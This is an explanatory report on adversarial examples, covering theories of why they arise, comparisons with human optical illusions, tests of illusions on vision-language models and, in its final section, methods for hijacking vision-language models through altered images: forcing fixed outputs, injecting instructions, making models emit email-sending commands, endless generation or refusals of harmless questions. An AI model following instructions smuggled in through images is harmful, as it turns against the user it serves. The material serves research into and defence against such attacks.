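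In one version of the experiment, the researchers gave each photograph a random new label. In the other, they followed a fixed rule, so that, for instance, every dog was labelled "cat" and every cat was labelled "frog". They used CIFAR-10 and a version of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, reduced to nine broad classes.

| Training pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on reduced ImageNet |
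|---|---|---|
| Original photographs, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed photographs, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed photographs, new labels by a fixed rule | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% or 11%. The last row is the most surprising, because a network that had learned from what people can see would label every real dog a "cat" and score close to zero. The new network must have learned patterns in the perturbations that also occur in unaltered photographs and predict the right label there. If the perturbations had exploited only quirks of the first classifier, the new network would have learned those quirks and done badly on real photographs.

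In a companion experiment, Ilyas and colleagues instead removed the fragile patterns. Using a network already trained to resist adversarial images, they made new pictures that produced the same internal responses in it as the originals. Each new picture started from an unrelated photograph, so that features the robust network did not use would no longer predict the label. Ordinary training on the new pictures gave 85.4% accuracy on normal CIFAR-10 photographs. Under attack with an L2 budget of 0.25, accuracy was 48.2%, compared with 4.5% after ordinary training on the originals and 82.5% after adversarial training. Changing only the data therefore produced a good part of the robustness, though much less than adversarial training did.

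Robustness can also require more data. Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues proved that, for an artificial dataset with d input values, a single example can be enough to learn an accurate classifier, while a robust one needs on the order of √d examples. Ilyas and colleagues see this as a natural consequence of their theory, because a network that has to ignore fragile patterns gets less information from each picture.

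### What the critics found

*A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) introduces six comments on the paper, all published in the online journal Distill. Two of the commenters, Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, were sceptical at first, but both independently reproduced the mislabelling experiment, and the dispute is about how to interpret the result.

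Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, checked whether visible features had slipped into the perturbations. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. After random relabelling, half of the pictures labelled "cat" show dogs, so the feature's original values no longer predict the label. But the attack may raise the feature by 0.1 in every picture with the new label "cat" and lower it by 0.1 in the rest, which leaves a faint signal that a network can amplify. Goh calculated that robust features could explain at least 23.5 percentage points of the 88% accuracy in the random version. He found no evidence of such leakage in the fixed-rule version, where a dog labelled "cat" still has a feature value of about −0.9, so the network learns the wrong association from it. The lower figures in the last row of the table are therefore more reliable evidence.

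Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, constructed adversarial images that exploit flaws in one classifier. These images don't fool other networks, and a network trained on them learns nothing that works on real pictures. He also designed an artificial dataset with no useful fragile features, and classifiers trained on it were still vulnerable because of overfitting or wrong labels in the training data. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), the original team of Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accepted both results but denied having claimed that adversarial images can never be bugs. They claimed that fixing the bugs would not be enough.

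Eric Wallace's *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* suggests instead that the new network may be copying the old one through its labels. He trained new networks on other sets of wrong labels, such as a model's own mistakes or its outputs for pictures from an unrelated dataset, and these networks also did well on correctly labeled test images. The original team replied that the new network can't be copying weights, because their experiment works between networks of different designs. They argued that it can only be copying features, which would not classify real photographs unless they were useful. I think this reply accounts for Wallace's results, but the results do show that success with wrong labels is less peculiar to adversarial images than it first seems.

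Later papers examine what the fragile features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many respond to small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than to meaningless accidents of the dataset. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that if fragile features were as useful as natural ones, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone. It concludes that they fail this stricter test. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates images that exploit fragile features from "adversarial bugs", which are blind spots in one set of weights.

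### Features that overlap inside the network

The remaining explanation concerns how a network stores features. Each layer represents a picture as a list of numbers, and researchers often treat a feature such as "wheel" as a direction in the space of those lists. A layer with 512 numbers has room for only 512 directions at right angles to one another. It can store more features if their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition. The overlap usually does little harm because most features are absent from any one picture. It is sometimes unavoidable, as in the classifier ResNet-18, which calculates scores for 1,000 labels from 512 numbers.

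An attacker can make the overlaps add up. Suppose the direction for "wheel" overlaps by 0.05 with each of 200 unrelated features. One of them, active at a strength of 0.1, raises the reading for "wheel" by 0.005, which is too little to matter. All 200, active at that same strength, raise it by 1, as though the picture contained a wheel. Natural pictures almost never activate that combination of features, so ordinary training doesn't prepare the network for it.

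Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested this in toy networks that compressed 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstructed them. The networks stored more features when each feature was rarer in the data, so the researchers could control superposition by changing how rare the features were. Vulnerability rose with superposition, except for a dip where the network stored features in pairs that pointed in exactly opposite directions. Conversely, training the networks to resist adversarial inputs made them store fewer features. In the case the researchers examined closely, the ordinary network had about twice as much interference between features as the adversarially trained one.

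Nobody knows how to adjust superposition directly in a full-sized network, so Gorton and Lewis's evidence from ResNet-18 is indirect. They used sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that try to split a layer's numbers into separate features. The autoencoders reconstructed the layers of robust ResNet-18s more accurately than those of non-robust ones, which is expected if robust networks store fewer features. Gorton and Lewis couldn't think of another reason for the improvement, but they didn't rule others out. They also counted active features in the last layer they studied. An ordinary picture activated 126 on average and a PGD image 351, but an image from the single-step sign method activated only 128.

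Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, predicted adversarial perturbations for toy networks. Each network had to compress an input into fewer numbers than there were classes, then identify the class with the most evidence in the input. The researchers calculated the perturbation that should work best from the directions in which a network stored the classes, and compared it with the one PGD found. The similarity was between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. When they allowed one number per class, the networks stored the classes at right angles, and 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial example.

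They then trained image classifiers with a narrow layer just before the output. In one example, a perturbation that turned "truck" into "car" also lowered the score for "horse" and raised the score for "ship", in line with how the directions for those labels overlapped. On CIFAR-10, the correlation between predicted and observed effects on labels other than the original and the target was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two numbers. It fell to 0.16 when the layer had ten numbers, one for each label.

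Some attacks still succeeded with ten numbers, so overlap between labels at the output explains little about those networks. Overlap in earlier layers might explain more, but the method needs features with known labels, which exist only at the output. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient to cause adversarial vulnerability, not that it is necessary. Gorton and Lewis take seriously the idea that it is the main cause, but their ResNet-18 results don't establish this. Neither group tested a VLM.

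### Which accounts are compatible, and what they predict about transfer

The linear account and superposition are compatible. Both rely on many small contributions that add up, and superposition helps explain which directions are sensitive. The fragile-features account is harder to reconcile with superposition. Ilyas and colleagues attribute a feature's fragility to how it appears in the data, while for Stevinson and colleagues the same feature could be robust in one network and fragile in another, depending on what it overlaps with. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) tries to connect the two accounts by proposing that adversarial training makes a network drop fragile features, which leaves fewer to store and so reduces overlap. In its experiments, adversarially trained networks dropped more features than ordinary ones, and the dropped features had caused more interference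 on average. The remaining features tended to form opposite pairs, the arrangement at which Gorton and Lewis had seen the dip in vulnerability.

The accounts differ more clearly in their predictions about transfer. The geometric theorems predict that every imperfect classifier has errors close to most pictures, but they don't explain why two classifiers should share them. Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues partly explain this in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (2017). They found that the adversarial directions around a picture span a space of about 25 dimensions, and that the larger these spaces are, the more likely it is that those of different models intersect.

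According to the linear explanation, how well a perturbation transfers between two models depends on how many of their weights have the same sign. If all the weights are the same size and 75% of the signs match, a perturbation made for one model moves the other's score half as much as it moves the first model's, or about 2.35 in the example with 150,528 pixel values. Even with 55% agreement, the score moves by about 0.47, almost 40 times the typical effect of random noise.

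If adversarial images exploit fragile features, they should transfer between networks that have learned the same patterns from similar data. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the pictures they had relabelled by the fixed rule. Adversarial images from the original network more often fooled the designs that learned more from those pictures. Consistent with this, Nakkiran's images did not transfer, and a new network trained on them learned nothing useful.

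The superposition explanation predicts that attacks will transfer, meaning that an attack made for one network will also work on another, when the two networks arrange their features alike. Stevinson and colleagues tested this with pairs of toy networks that differed only in their random starting weights. When the classes in the data were unrelated, each network arranged them in its own way and 5% of the attacks transferred. When classes tended to occur in pairs, 33% transferred, and when a single pattern linked all the classes, 98% did.

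Shared features alone can't easily explain the 5% result, because both networks in each pair had learned the same task from the same kind of data. The two accounts are harder to tell apart with real photographs. Stevinson and colleagues' image classifiers developed similar overlaps from different random starts, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.99, so both accounts predict that adversarial images will often transfer between these classifiers.

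## How far does the comparison with optical illusions hold?

In a February 2017 post, OpenAI wrote that adversarial examples are "like optical illusions for machines". The phrase gave general readers a familiar picture of a system that usually works well but goes wrong on certain inputs. The post is mostly about security, and it presents adversarial examples as a concrete safety problem that researchers could start on at once and as evidence that even simple models can behave in ways their designers didn't intend. It doesn't develop the comparison with illusions or claim that people and networks err for the same reasons.

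The vision scientist Edward Adelson published the checker shadow illusion in 1995. It shows a cylinder casting a shadow on a chessboard. A light square inside the shadow and a dark square outside it have exactly the same grey value, yet the one in the shadow looks much lighter. The usual explanation is that human vision allows for the shadow, since a surface that reflects as much light in shade as another does outside it must be paler. That inference would be correct on a real chessboard.

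### The checker shadow and the adversarial image

People find illusions by noticing or drawing a strange figure, and others confirm the effect by looking at it. An attacker calculates an adversarial image from the slopes of a model's loss, and nobody can measure such slopes in a brain. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, by Gamaleldin Elsayed and colleagues, notes that illusions generally don't look like small changes to photographs.

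Illusions and adversarial images also differ in what an observer who isn't fooled can see. In the checker shadow illusion, the cylinder and its shadow are in plain view, and anyone who covers the surrounding squares or reads the pixel values can confirm that the greys match. With an adversarial image, the observer who isn't fooled is usually a person, who sees nothing wrong or at most a faint texture that seems meaningless. But Elsayed and colleagues point out that the definition of an adversarial image doesn't require the change to be invisible. If it did, no image could be adversarial for humans, because a change that alters what a person sees can't be invisible to that person.

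The same drawing of the checker shadow illusion works on nearly everyone, and it still works when redrawn in other sizes and colours, because the effect depends on the arrangement of light and dark. An adversarial perturbation usually has to line up with its photograph pixel by pixel. Elsayed and colleagues tested this on two networks that they had not used to calculate the perturbations. Correctly placed perturbations succeeded between 57% and 89% of the time, depending on the pictures. When the researchers turned the same perturbations upside down before adding them, the networks' answers changed on fewer than 1.5% of pictures.

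The last difference is that a person who has measured the squares can say they are equal while still seeing them as unequal. Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, makes this point about the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which fins at the ends of two equal lines make them look unequal, and argues that such persistence makes illusions informative about perception rather than judgement. This can't happen with a classifier, because the label is its only answer and nobody can tell it about the error without changing its weights. A VLM does accept corrections in words, so researchers can test whether it shows something like the human pattern.

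### Pictures shown for a fraction of a second

The more direct test of the analogy is to show adversarial images to people, as Elsayed and colleagues did in 2018 with 38 participants. A photograph appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by ten high-contrast noise patterns that cut short any further processing of it. The participant then pressed one of two buttons to choose between "cat" and "dog", spiders and snakes, or broccoli and cabbage, depending on the session.

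The study showed each picture only briefly because people make some mistakes at that speed even on unaltered pictures, so a small additional effect becomes measurable. The short exposure also gives the brain little time to use its feedback connections, which probably makes its processing more like that of the study's networks, where information flows only forwards.

The researchers calculated each perturbation on ten classifiers at once, because changes that fool many models are more likely to fool another. They also put a blurring step in front of each classifier to imitate the eye, which sees less detail away from the centre of gaze. Each pixel value could change by up to 32 on a scale of 0 to 255, four times the common limit of 8. People could see the changes, but with time to look they would still give most of the pictures their original label.

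Participants made more mistakes on these pictures than on pictures with the same perturbation turned upside down. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, report the results again with an effect size. The error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval), and Cohen's d, which divides a difference by the typical variation in the measurements, was 0.66. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. Accuracy was lower with the upright perturbation in 61 of 91 cases, counting each participant once for every pair of categories they saw, so the effect wasn't universal.

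People might make more errors on a perturbed picture of a cat because the cat is harder to recognize, not because they see a dog. Elsayed and colleagues therefore included pictures for which neither button was right. For example, they might perturb an airplane towards "dog", at a slightly larger budget of 40/255, and ask whether it was a cat or a dog. With all three pairs of categories, people chose the targeted label more often than chance. The bias was statistically reliable when they answered quickly but not when they answered slowly.

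When Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat-and-dog task with 50 people and no time limit, the error rate was 13.5% with the correctly placed perturbations and 8.9% with the flipped ones. Some of the extra errors may come from damage to the picture rather than an illusion. The researchers accept that large perturbations may cover the parts people need to tell the two animals apart, though this can't easily explain the airplane result.

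### Unlimited time and nearly identical pictures

When the changes are smaller and people have more time to look, the original content of a photograph determines almost every answer, which hides any influence of the perturbation. Veerabadran and colleagues avoided this problem by showing participants two altered copies of the same photograph side by side, for as long as they wanted, and asking a question such as "Which image looks more cat-like?" Because both copies have the same original content, that content gives no reason to choose one over the other.

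They ran three versions of the experiment, each with nearly 400 people and with budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 out of 255. Each version has a weakness that another avoids:

| The two copies | Strength | Weakness | Choices in the predicted direction (95% interval, all budgets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat made more cat-like, and the same cat made less cat-like | The question makes sense | One copy may only look sharper | 53–55% |
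| Another object changed towards "cat", and the same object with that perturbation mirrored | Both copies contain the same amount and kind of change | One copy may look more distorted | 55–57% |
| Another object changed towards "cat", and the same object changed towards "truck" | The same pair appears with both questions | The question sounds absurd | 55–57% |

The last version is the most convincing because participants' choices depended on the question, and in the direction the networks predicted. Participants who always picked the sharper or more distorted copy would have picked the same one whether the question was about cats or trucks.

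People showed a measurable bias even when no pixel value had moved by more than 2 steps out of 255. At that limit, people in the last version chose the predicted copy on 52% of trials. The effect sizes across the three versions were 0.18 to 0.20. A network that the researchers had not used to make the pictures chose the predicted copy 85.3% of the time.

A rate of 52% is too close to the 50% expected by chance to notice in one person. Someone who guesses on 100 trials has more than a one-in-three chance of getting 52 or more right, so it takes hundreds of participants to tell this bias from luck. If people followed the perturbation on some trials and guessed on the rest, 52% would mean following it on 4% of trials, while the network's 85.3% would mean 71%. Participants typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily, according to *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans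 too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024), a summary of the work for Google DeepMind.

The alterations did influence people's choices, but they didn't fool people the way they can fool a classifier, which may label an altered picture of a vase "cat" with high confidence. The participants still saw a vase, and the experiment required them to choose between two vases. People made relatively few errors when Veerabadran and colleagues asked them to classify single altered pictures, even at the largest budget, 16/255. A more practical worry in the paper is that someone could automatically apply a weak bias to a very large number of pictures. The experiments tested only physical categories such as cats and bottles, so it is unknown whether such a bias could, for example, make a politician look more trustworthy.

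### Larger changes that people do report

*Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) reports far larger effects from perturbations calculated on different networks. These were versions of ResNet-50, a standard classifier, trained on adversarial images to make them resistant to attack. Many of the faint patterns that fool an ordinary network don't affect a resistant one, so an attack on it has to change something more substantial in the picture.

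The researchers recruited 119 people online, showed each picture for 200 milliseconds, and offered nine categories, including dog, bird, fish and crab. With an L2 budget of 30, people chose something other than the original category about 90% of the time. When the researchers aimed for a particular category, people chose it 60% of the time, against about 11% for random guessing. The method also worked on photographs from phones and social media (55%) and on pictures that began as random noise (70%). Perturbations from an ordinary ResNet-50 had no targeted effect on people, and neither did blending in a photograph of the target category within the same budget.

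Whether a budget of 30 is small depends on the comparison. Two photographs from the dataset are typically about 130 apart. The supplement to the published version of *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs* reports that random noise of size 30 raises people's error rate only from 11.6% to 13.4%. But a budget of 30 spread evenly over the picture changes every pixel value by about 20 steps out of 255, well over the common limit of 8. Developers commonly train such resistant networks with an L2 budget of only 3.

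The effect doesn't depend on brief viewing, as the 2018 effect partly did. In a test at a budget of 20, the share of disrupted answers stayed about the same when people saw the pictures for up to 800 milliseconds. Viewing time was still limited, but that is long enough to recognise an ordinary photograph comfortably.

Gaziv and colleagues found no targeted effect from an ordinary network, while Veerabadran and colleagues found a bias with ordinary networks and much smaller changes. These results are compatible because the tasks differ in sensitivity. People naming a single picture from nine options rely on its main content, but people comparing two copies of a picture can rely only on the perturbations. Veerabadran and colleagues also calculated their perturbations on six networks at once, which tends to favour changes that work more widely.

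In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues left two possibilities open. People with enough time might be more robust than networks because of the brain's feedback connections, or they might be just as vulnerable, but to pictures that an attack on a forward-only network can't find. Gaziv and colleagues showed that attacks on better-chosen networks do find pictures that change people's answers. However, the pictures still had to be changed about twice as much to disrupt people's answers as to disrupt a second resistant network's to the same degree.

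It is harder to establish that these people were fooled than it is with the checker-shadow illusion. A light meter can show that the illusion's two squares are equally grey, but the label "dog" depends on human judgement. Elsayed and colleagues could say that they had fooled hurried viewers because unhurried viewers still gave the original label. They warned that anyone who wanted to fool people without a time limit would need a better standard than human labelling. If most people call an altered picture of a dog a bird, and still do after looking longer, it is at least as reasonable to say that the picture now shows a bird as to say that they are mistaken.

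### Shared sensitivity, or visible traces of the target?

Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are sensitive to the same subtle statistics of natural images. These are regularities in how groups of pixels vary together, beyond simple properties such as overall brightness. They argue this mainly because perturbations from two very different kinds of network both biased people. One kind applies small local filters, somewhat like the early visual system. The other compares patches from across the whole picture, which has no obvious counterpart in the early visual system. The effect therefore can't be explained mainly by how closely a network resembles the brain's anatomy. Their conclusion also fits the theory that adversarial images exploit fragile but real features of the target category.

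However, the correlation between how strongly a picture biased people and how strongly it biased a separate network was only 0.13 to 0.29, depending on the version of the experiment.

A less surprising explanation is that the perturbation adds a faint drawing of the target. If so, a participant who picks one of two omelettes as more cat-like is not making an error, because that copy contains slightly more of a cat's visual features. Comparing the two kinds of network also gives this explanation some support. Veerabadran and colleagues showed 396 people pairs of images in which each kind had pushed the same photograph towards the same target, with a perturbation limit of 16/255. People chose the image from the patch-comparing networks on roughly 60% to 63% of trials, an effect size of 0.91 and by far the largest in the paper. Those perturbations contained more edges, and people tended to choose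 the copy whose perturbation had the stronger edges, though the correlation was only 0.16.

Elsayed and colleagues had noticed something similar but hadn't tested it formally. Their perturbations often strengthened or broke up the edges of objects and altered textures. In one example, an image of a cat perturbed towards "dog" looked more like a dog as they added more networks to the calculation. They chose that cat because it already resembled a dog, so the example doesn't show how common the effect is.

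Psychologists have had a related dispute over cruder pictures. *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, by Zhou and Firestone (2019), used mainly synthetic patterns that look like nothing in particular but that a network confidently labels. People could often predict the network's label, which Zhou and Firestone took as evidence that humans and machines rely on similar features to a meaningful degree.

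Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers reanalysed the data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020) and reached a much less favourable conclusion. In one experiment, people chose among 48 labels for each of 48 pictures, and the original analysis found that about 90% of participants agreed with the network more often than chance. But that figure included anyone who matched the network on as few as two pictures. The average participant matched it on about 10% of pictures, compared with 2% expected from guessing, and no participant matched it on as many as half.

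Dujmović and colleagues then tested whether the remaining agreement between people and the network came from educated guesses. One picture shows a glowing orange curve, which the network labels "volcano". That label is easy to guess when the alternatives are random, so the researchers replaced them with others that also fit an orange curve, such as "lighter" and "table lamp". Over ten pictures, agreement was 49.8% with random alternatives and 28.5% with competing ones, where chance would give 25%. The network had given its label more than 99% confidence when choosing among 1,000 labels.

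This criticism doesn't apply directly to the 2023 experiments, which used altered photographs instead of synthetic patterns, but it does show how easily a forced choice can make a superficial resemblance look like agreement. The participants who chose between a "cat" copy and a "truck" copy may also have responded to simple features such as rounder or straighter edges, without any impression of a cat. Veerabadran and colleagues checked whether more noticeable perturbations had more influence and found no credible evidence that they did, which weakens the simplest version of the objection.

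Visible traces of the target seem the better explanation for Gaziv and colleagues' pictures, where the changes are large enough for most people to report the target. The experiments don't settle which explanation is right at a budget of 2/255, where participants feel they are guessing. Even a faint drawing of a cat would be a feature that people and networks share, so the two explanations differ mainly over how subtle that feature is.

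### Do vision-language models see human illusions?

Researchers have also tested the analogy in the opposite direction, by showing human illusions to VLMs. These tests are hard to interpret because the training data includes the famous illusions and their explanations. A model trained on the checker-shadow illusion can correctly answer that the two squares are the same shade, or that one looks lighter, without comparing them. *The Illusion-Illusion* (2024), by Tomer Ullman, reports that VLMs identify illusions even in images that contain none.

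In *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models from 2025 on 27 illusions and on altered versions in which the correct answer was reversed. For example, two circles that only look unequal in the original might really be unequal in the altered version. A model scored a point only if it answered both "are they the same?" and "are they different?" correctly. GPT-5 scored 91.7% on the original illusions and 4.5% on the altered ones, though people readily notice the changes once they are strong enough. Its high score on the originals is therefore poor evidence that it compared the circles.

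Sun and colleagues conclude that GPT-5's memory of the figures overrode what was in the picture. That is probably part of the explanation, but GPT-5 also did badly on control pictures, which lack the elements that cause the illusion. Its score on them fell from 96.6% to 52.2% when the researchers made the same kind of change, and fell further as the change became stronger, although a larger difference should be easier to see. Telling GPT-5 to ignore prior knowledge didn't solve the problem. On size illusions, the instruction raised its score on the changed pictures by 64 percentage points but lowered it on the originals by 84, which looks more like a switch from one default answer to the other than careful comparison.

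Watanabe tested newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, and came closer to the human test of persistence. He drew 300 new pictures of 25 illusions. Some reversed the illusion, so that the other line should look longer or the other square lighter. A model that always prefers the answer "top" would therefore name the illusory side only half the time. Other pictures left out the elements that cause the illusion. He asked about every picture in eight ways and collected 460,800 answers.

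Sonnet gave the illusory answer less than 1% of the time when asked which line or square was actually longer or lighter. When asked how the picture looked, it gave illusory answers, even after the prompt had stated the truth. In that last case, with reasoning mode on, 85% of Sonnet's answers that named a side named the illusory one, and for the checker shadow practically all of them did. Haiku gave the same result for the checker shadow with reasoning on, but chose between the squares almost at random with reasoning off.

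Watanabe also falsely told the models that the side opposite the illusion was slightly larger. Sonnet mostly repeated this when the picture contained no illusion, but on the illusions it usually named the side that the illusion makes look larger. This suggests that the picture influenced the answer to some extent. Recognition of famous figures clearly mattered too. In the Kanizsa triangle, three notched discs make people see a triangle that isn't there. When Watanabe turned the notches outwards, which removes the effect for people, the models still reported a triangle at least 90% of the time.

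A model that answers correctly about the fact but gives the illusory answer about the appearance resembles a person who has measured the squares but still sees the illusion. But the model could also have learned from text how people describe such pictures, and Watanabe says his data can't distinguish between these explanations. He tested only one developer's models. He also didn't show the new drawings to people, so he took the expected human answers from earlier research.

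## How can a picture make a model act as if it had been given an instruction?

NVIDIA's engineers only had to change the scores of single tokens to make PaliGemma 2 answer "go" at a red light. An attacker can target a whole sentence in much the same way, by choosing the text, measuring how improbable it is as an answer, and adjusting the pixels until the model outputs it.

An adversarial image can force one fixed output, whatever the user asks. It can also make the model answer as if the prompt included extra text, such as a false statement to treat as fact. Or it can give the model's answers a particular tone or viewpoint while they still describe the picture correctly. A user would probably notice a fixed output that ignores the question, but might have no reason to suspect a slanted answer.

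### From a target label to a target text

The probability of each token in a VLM's answer depends on the picture, the question and the tokens already written, so the probability of a whole text is a product with one factor per token. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign gives a loss. With x′ for the altered picture, q for the question and y₁, y₂ and so on for the tokens of the target text, it is

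L(x′, q) = −log P(y₁ | x′, q) − log P(y₂ | x′, q, y₁) − log P(y₃ | x′, q, y₁, y₂) − …

Suppose the target text has four tokens, and with the original picture their probabilities are 0.01, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.9. The probability of the whole text is then about 0.005, and the loss is 4.6 + 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 5.3. Most of the loss comes from the first token, so in this example the attacker mainly has to get the model to start the answer. A language model tends to finish a familiar sentence once it has begun.

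*Attention Hijacking* describes a way to calculate this loss with less compute. The attacker feeds the target text to the model as though the model had already written it, and gets the probabilities for every position in a single pass. Otherwise, the model would have to write out an answer at every step of the search, and the gradient would have to run back through the whole answer.

The disadvantage is that nobody supplies the correct earlier tokens when the model answers a real user, so one wrong token can spoil everything after it. If software picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, a 50-token target with a 99% probability for each token comes out complete only about 60% of the time.

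The attacker also doesn't know what the user will ask. The remedy is to average the loss over many questions:

L(x′) = [L(x′, q₁) + L(x′, q₂) + … + L(x′, q_N)] / N

In *Image Hijacks*, Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023) did this with the 52,000 instructions in a public dataset, then tested the finished image on 1,000 instructions they had kept out of the calculation. They used ordinary PGD for the search and rounded the pixel values at the end.

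### Why pixels are easier to adjust than words

An attacker could try to do the same with text. The gradient shows how to shift the vector that represents each word, but a slightly shifted vector almost never matches another word. The attacker therefore has to swap one whole word or token for another and check whether the loss fell. Pixel values are also limited to whole numbers, but these are so closely spaced that rounding moves each value by only a small part of the change an attack usually allows.

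*Attention Hijacking* appended extra text vectors to a question and adjusted them freely, without requiring them to match real words. PGD then produced the target answer every time with the original picture and 91% of the time with unrelated pictures. So text is also easy to attack when it can vary smoothly, and the restriction to real words makes attacks harder.

Researchers call such freely adjusted vectors a soft prompt. Users can't type a soft prompt into a chat window, but an image encoder turns pixels into similar vectors. In *Self-interpreting Adversarial Images*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) therefore treat an adversarial image as a way to deliver a soft prompt to a model that accepts only ordinary files.

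Bailey and colleagues compared text and image attacks on LLaVA, an openly published VLM. For the text attack, they used the best method known at the time to choose 32 tokens, which they added to the end of every user's message. The tokens made LLaVA output exactly the target sentence 13.5% of the time, compared with 99% for an image with a budget of 8/255.

The gap is probably smaller than those figures suggest. Most of the outputs that the strict scoring counted as failures contained the target sentence followed by stray tokens. The researchers chose 32 tokens because they thought LLaVA used that many for a picture. But LLaVA's encoder divides a picture into patches 14 pixels across, so even a 224 by 224 picture becomes 256 vectors. The image attack may therefore have controlled more of the model's input.

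In *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that adding random noise to the picture changed the output probabilities more than replacing words in the question with synonyms. This is weaker evidence, because there is no common unit for comparing an amount of noise with a synonym. They also give a proof that models tolerate less change in pictures than in text, but it has a similar problem because it compares distances between pictures with distances between word vectors.

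### Forcing a fixed output

Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues (2023), in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*, gave early demonstrations of prompt injection through images and sound recordings. Prompt injection means placing instructions in material a model processes so that it follows them instead of its user. In their scenario, the victim is a user who asks an unmodified model about a picture that somebody else has altered. They note that even a model with no connection to the outside world is exposed, because an unsuspecting user can give it the picture.

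Some of their images made the model follow an instruction for the rest of the conversation. Zhang and colleagues explain that the model first outputs the instruction as text, then follows it if the software feeds that reply back in as part of the conversation. The model does read a command in this case, but the command is in its own earlier reply, where the user can also see it. Zhang and colleagues also point out that these were only examples, with no systematic measurement.

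Bailey and colleagues tested the attack on the version of LLaVA built on LLaMA-2-13B-Chat. They tried to make the model output a sentence telling the user to download a guide from a certain website, and they counted only exact matches. The attack succeeded on 94% of new instructions with a budget of 4/255 and never succeeded with 2/255. The strict scoring may exaggerate how abrupt this change is, because an output with one wrong character counts as a failure, just as an ordinary answer does.

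In another test, the output had to depend on what the user wrote. The image made LLaVA copy the user's message into a correctly formatted command to send an email, which matters most for agents that carry out such commands. This worked 80% of the time with pixel changes of up to 4/255 and 73% with changes of up to 8/255. The larger limit can't make the task harder, because it allows every image the smaller one does, so the lower figure only means the search ended at a worse image.

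Bailey and colleagues also tried changing only one square of the picture, without limiting how visible the change was. When the square stayed in one place, a 60-by-60-pixel square, about 7% of the picture, made the model output the fixed sentence 95% of the time. When its position varied at random, a 120-by-120-pixel square never worked, but a 160-by-160-pixel square, about half the picture, worked 98% of the time.

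In 2025, Wang and colleagues extended this kind of control to four openly published models: LLaVA, Qwen2-VL, Phi-3 and DeepSeek-VL. They could not control LLaVA exactly with ordinary PGD, which they attributed to the abruptness of clipping and to errors that build up when a loss runs through many tokens. Their method, the Vision-language model Manipulation Attack (VMA), adapts the size of each pixel's step to its recent gradients. It also avoids clipping by rewriting the pixel values in terms of another variable, much as Carlini and Wagner had done for classifiers.

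They combined 10 pictures, 10 target texts and 5 prompts, and VMA produced the target about 90% of the time on average. The paper reports identical rates for Phi-3 and DeepSeek-VL on four of the five prompts (96%, 93%, 78% and 92%), which may be a copying error, so the comparison between those two models is less reliable than the overall result. PGD does not always fail on LLaVA. In the tests in *Attention Hijacking*, it produced the target 69% of the time on LLaVA-1.5, 93% on InternVL-2.5 and 27% on Qwen2.5-VL.

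An attacker can change how a model behaves without specifying its whole answer. A model stops writing when it outputs a special end token, and Wang and colleagues used VMA to delay that token. With a budget of 4/255, over 70% of the attacks kept the models writing until they reached the 10,000-token limit, and the average answer took more than 200 times as long. At least 88% of the time, images altered within the same budget also made the models refuse harmless questions that they normally answered. The same technique can protect pictures by making models describe them with random tokens. When Wang and colleagues tried this on 874 Van Gogh paintings at 4/255, it worked on 78% to 90% of them, depending on the model.

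Some of their other success rates should be compared with the rate for an unaltered picture. In one set of tests, the image had to make the model do a different task from the one the user requested, such as writing a caption instead of naming the main object. Phi-3 "succeeded" 81% of the time with an unaltered picture, because a normal answer to one request often also counts as an answer to the other. With a perturbation of 4/255 the rate rose to 98%, so the perturbation added only 17 percentage points.

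### When the question changes

An image calculated for one question often stops working when the user asks another. *Attention Hijacking* measured this with five target answers of different lengths, including "Sorry, I cannot assist with it." An attack counted as successful only if the output matched the target exactly. The results below are for a budget of 16/255. "Reworded" means a new question with the same meaning as the one used in the calculation, and "unrelated" means a question about something else.

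| Model | Attack | Same question | Reworded | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL-2.5 | PGD | 92.8% | 34.1% | 3.5% |
| InternVL-2.5 | VMA | 94.4% | 3.5% | 0.1% |
| InternVL-2.5 | Attention Hijacking | 97.8% | 97.1% | 95.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | PGD | 26.8% | 12.2% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | VMA | 85.6% | 15.0% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Attention Hijacking | 88.0% | 79.0% | 66.2% |

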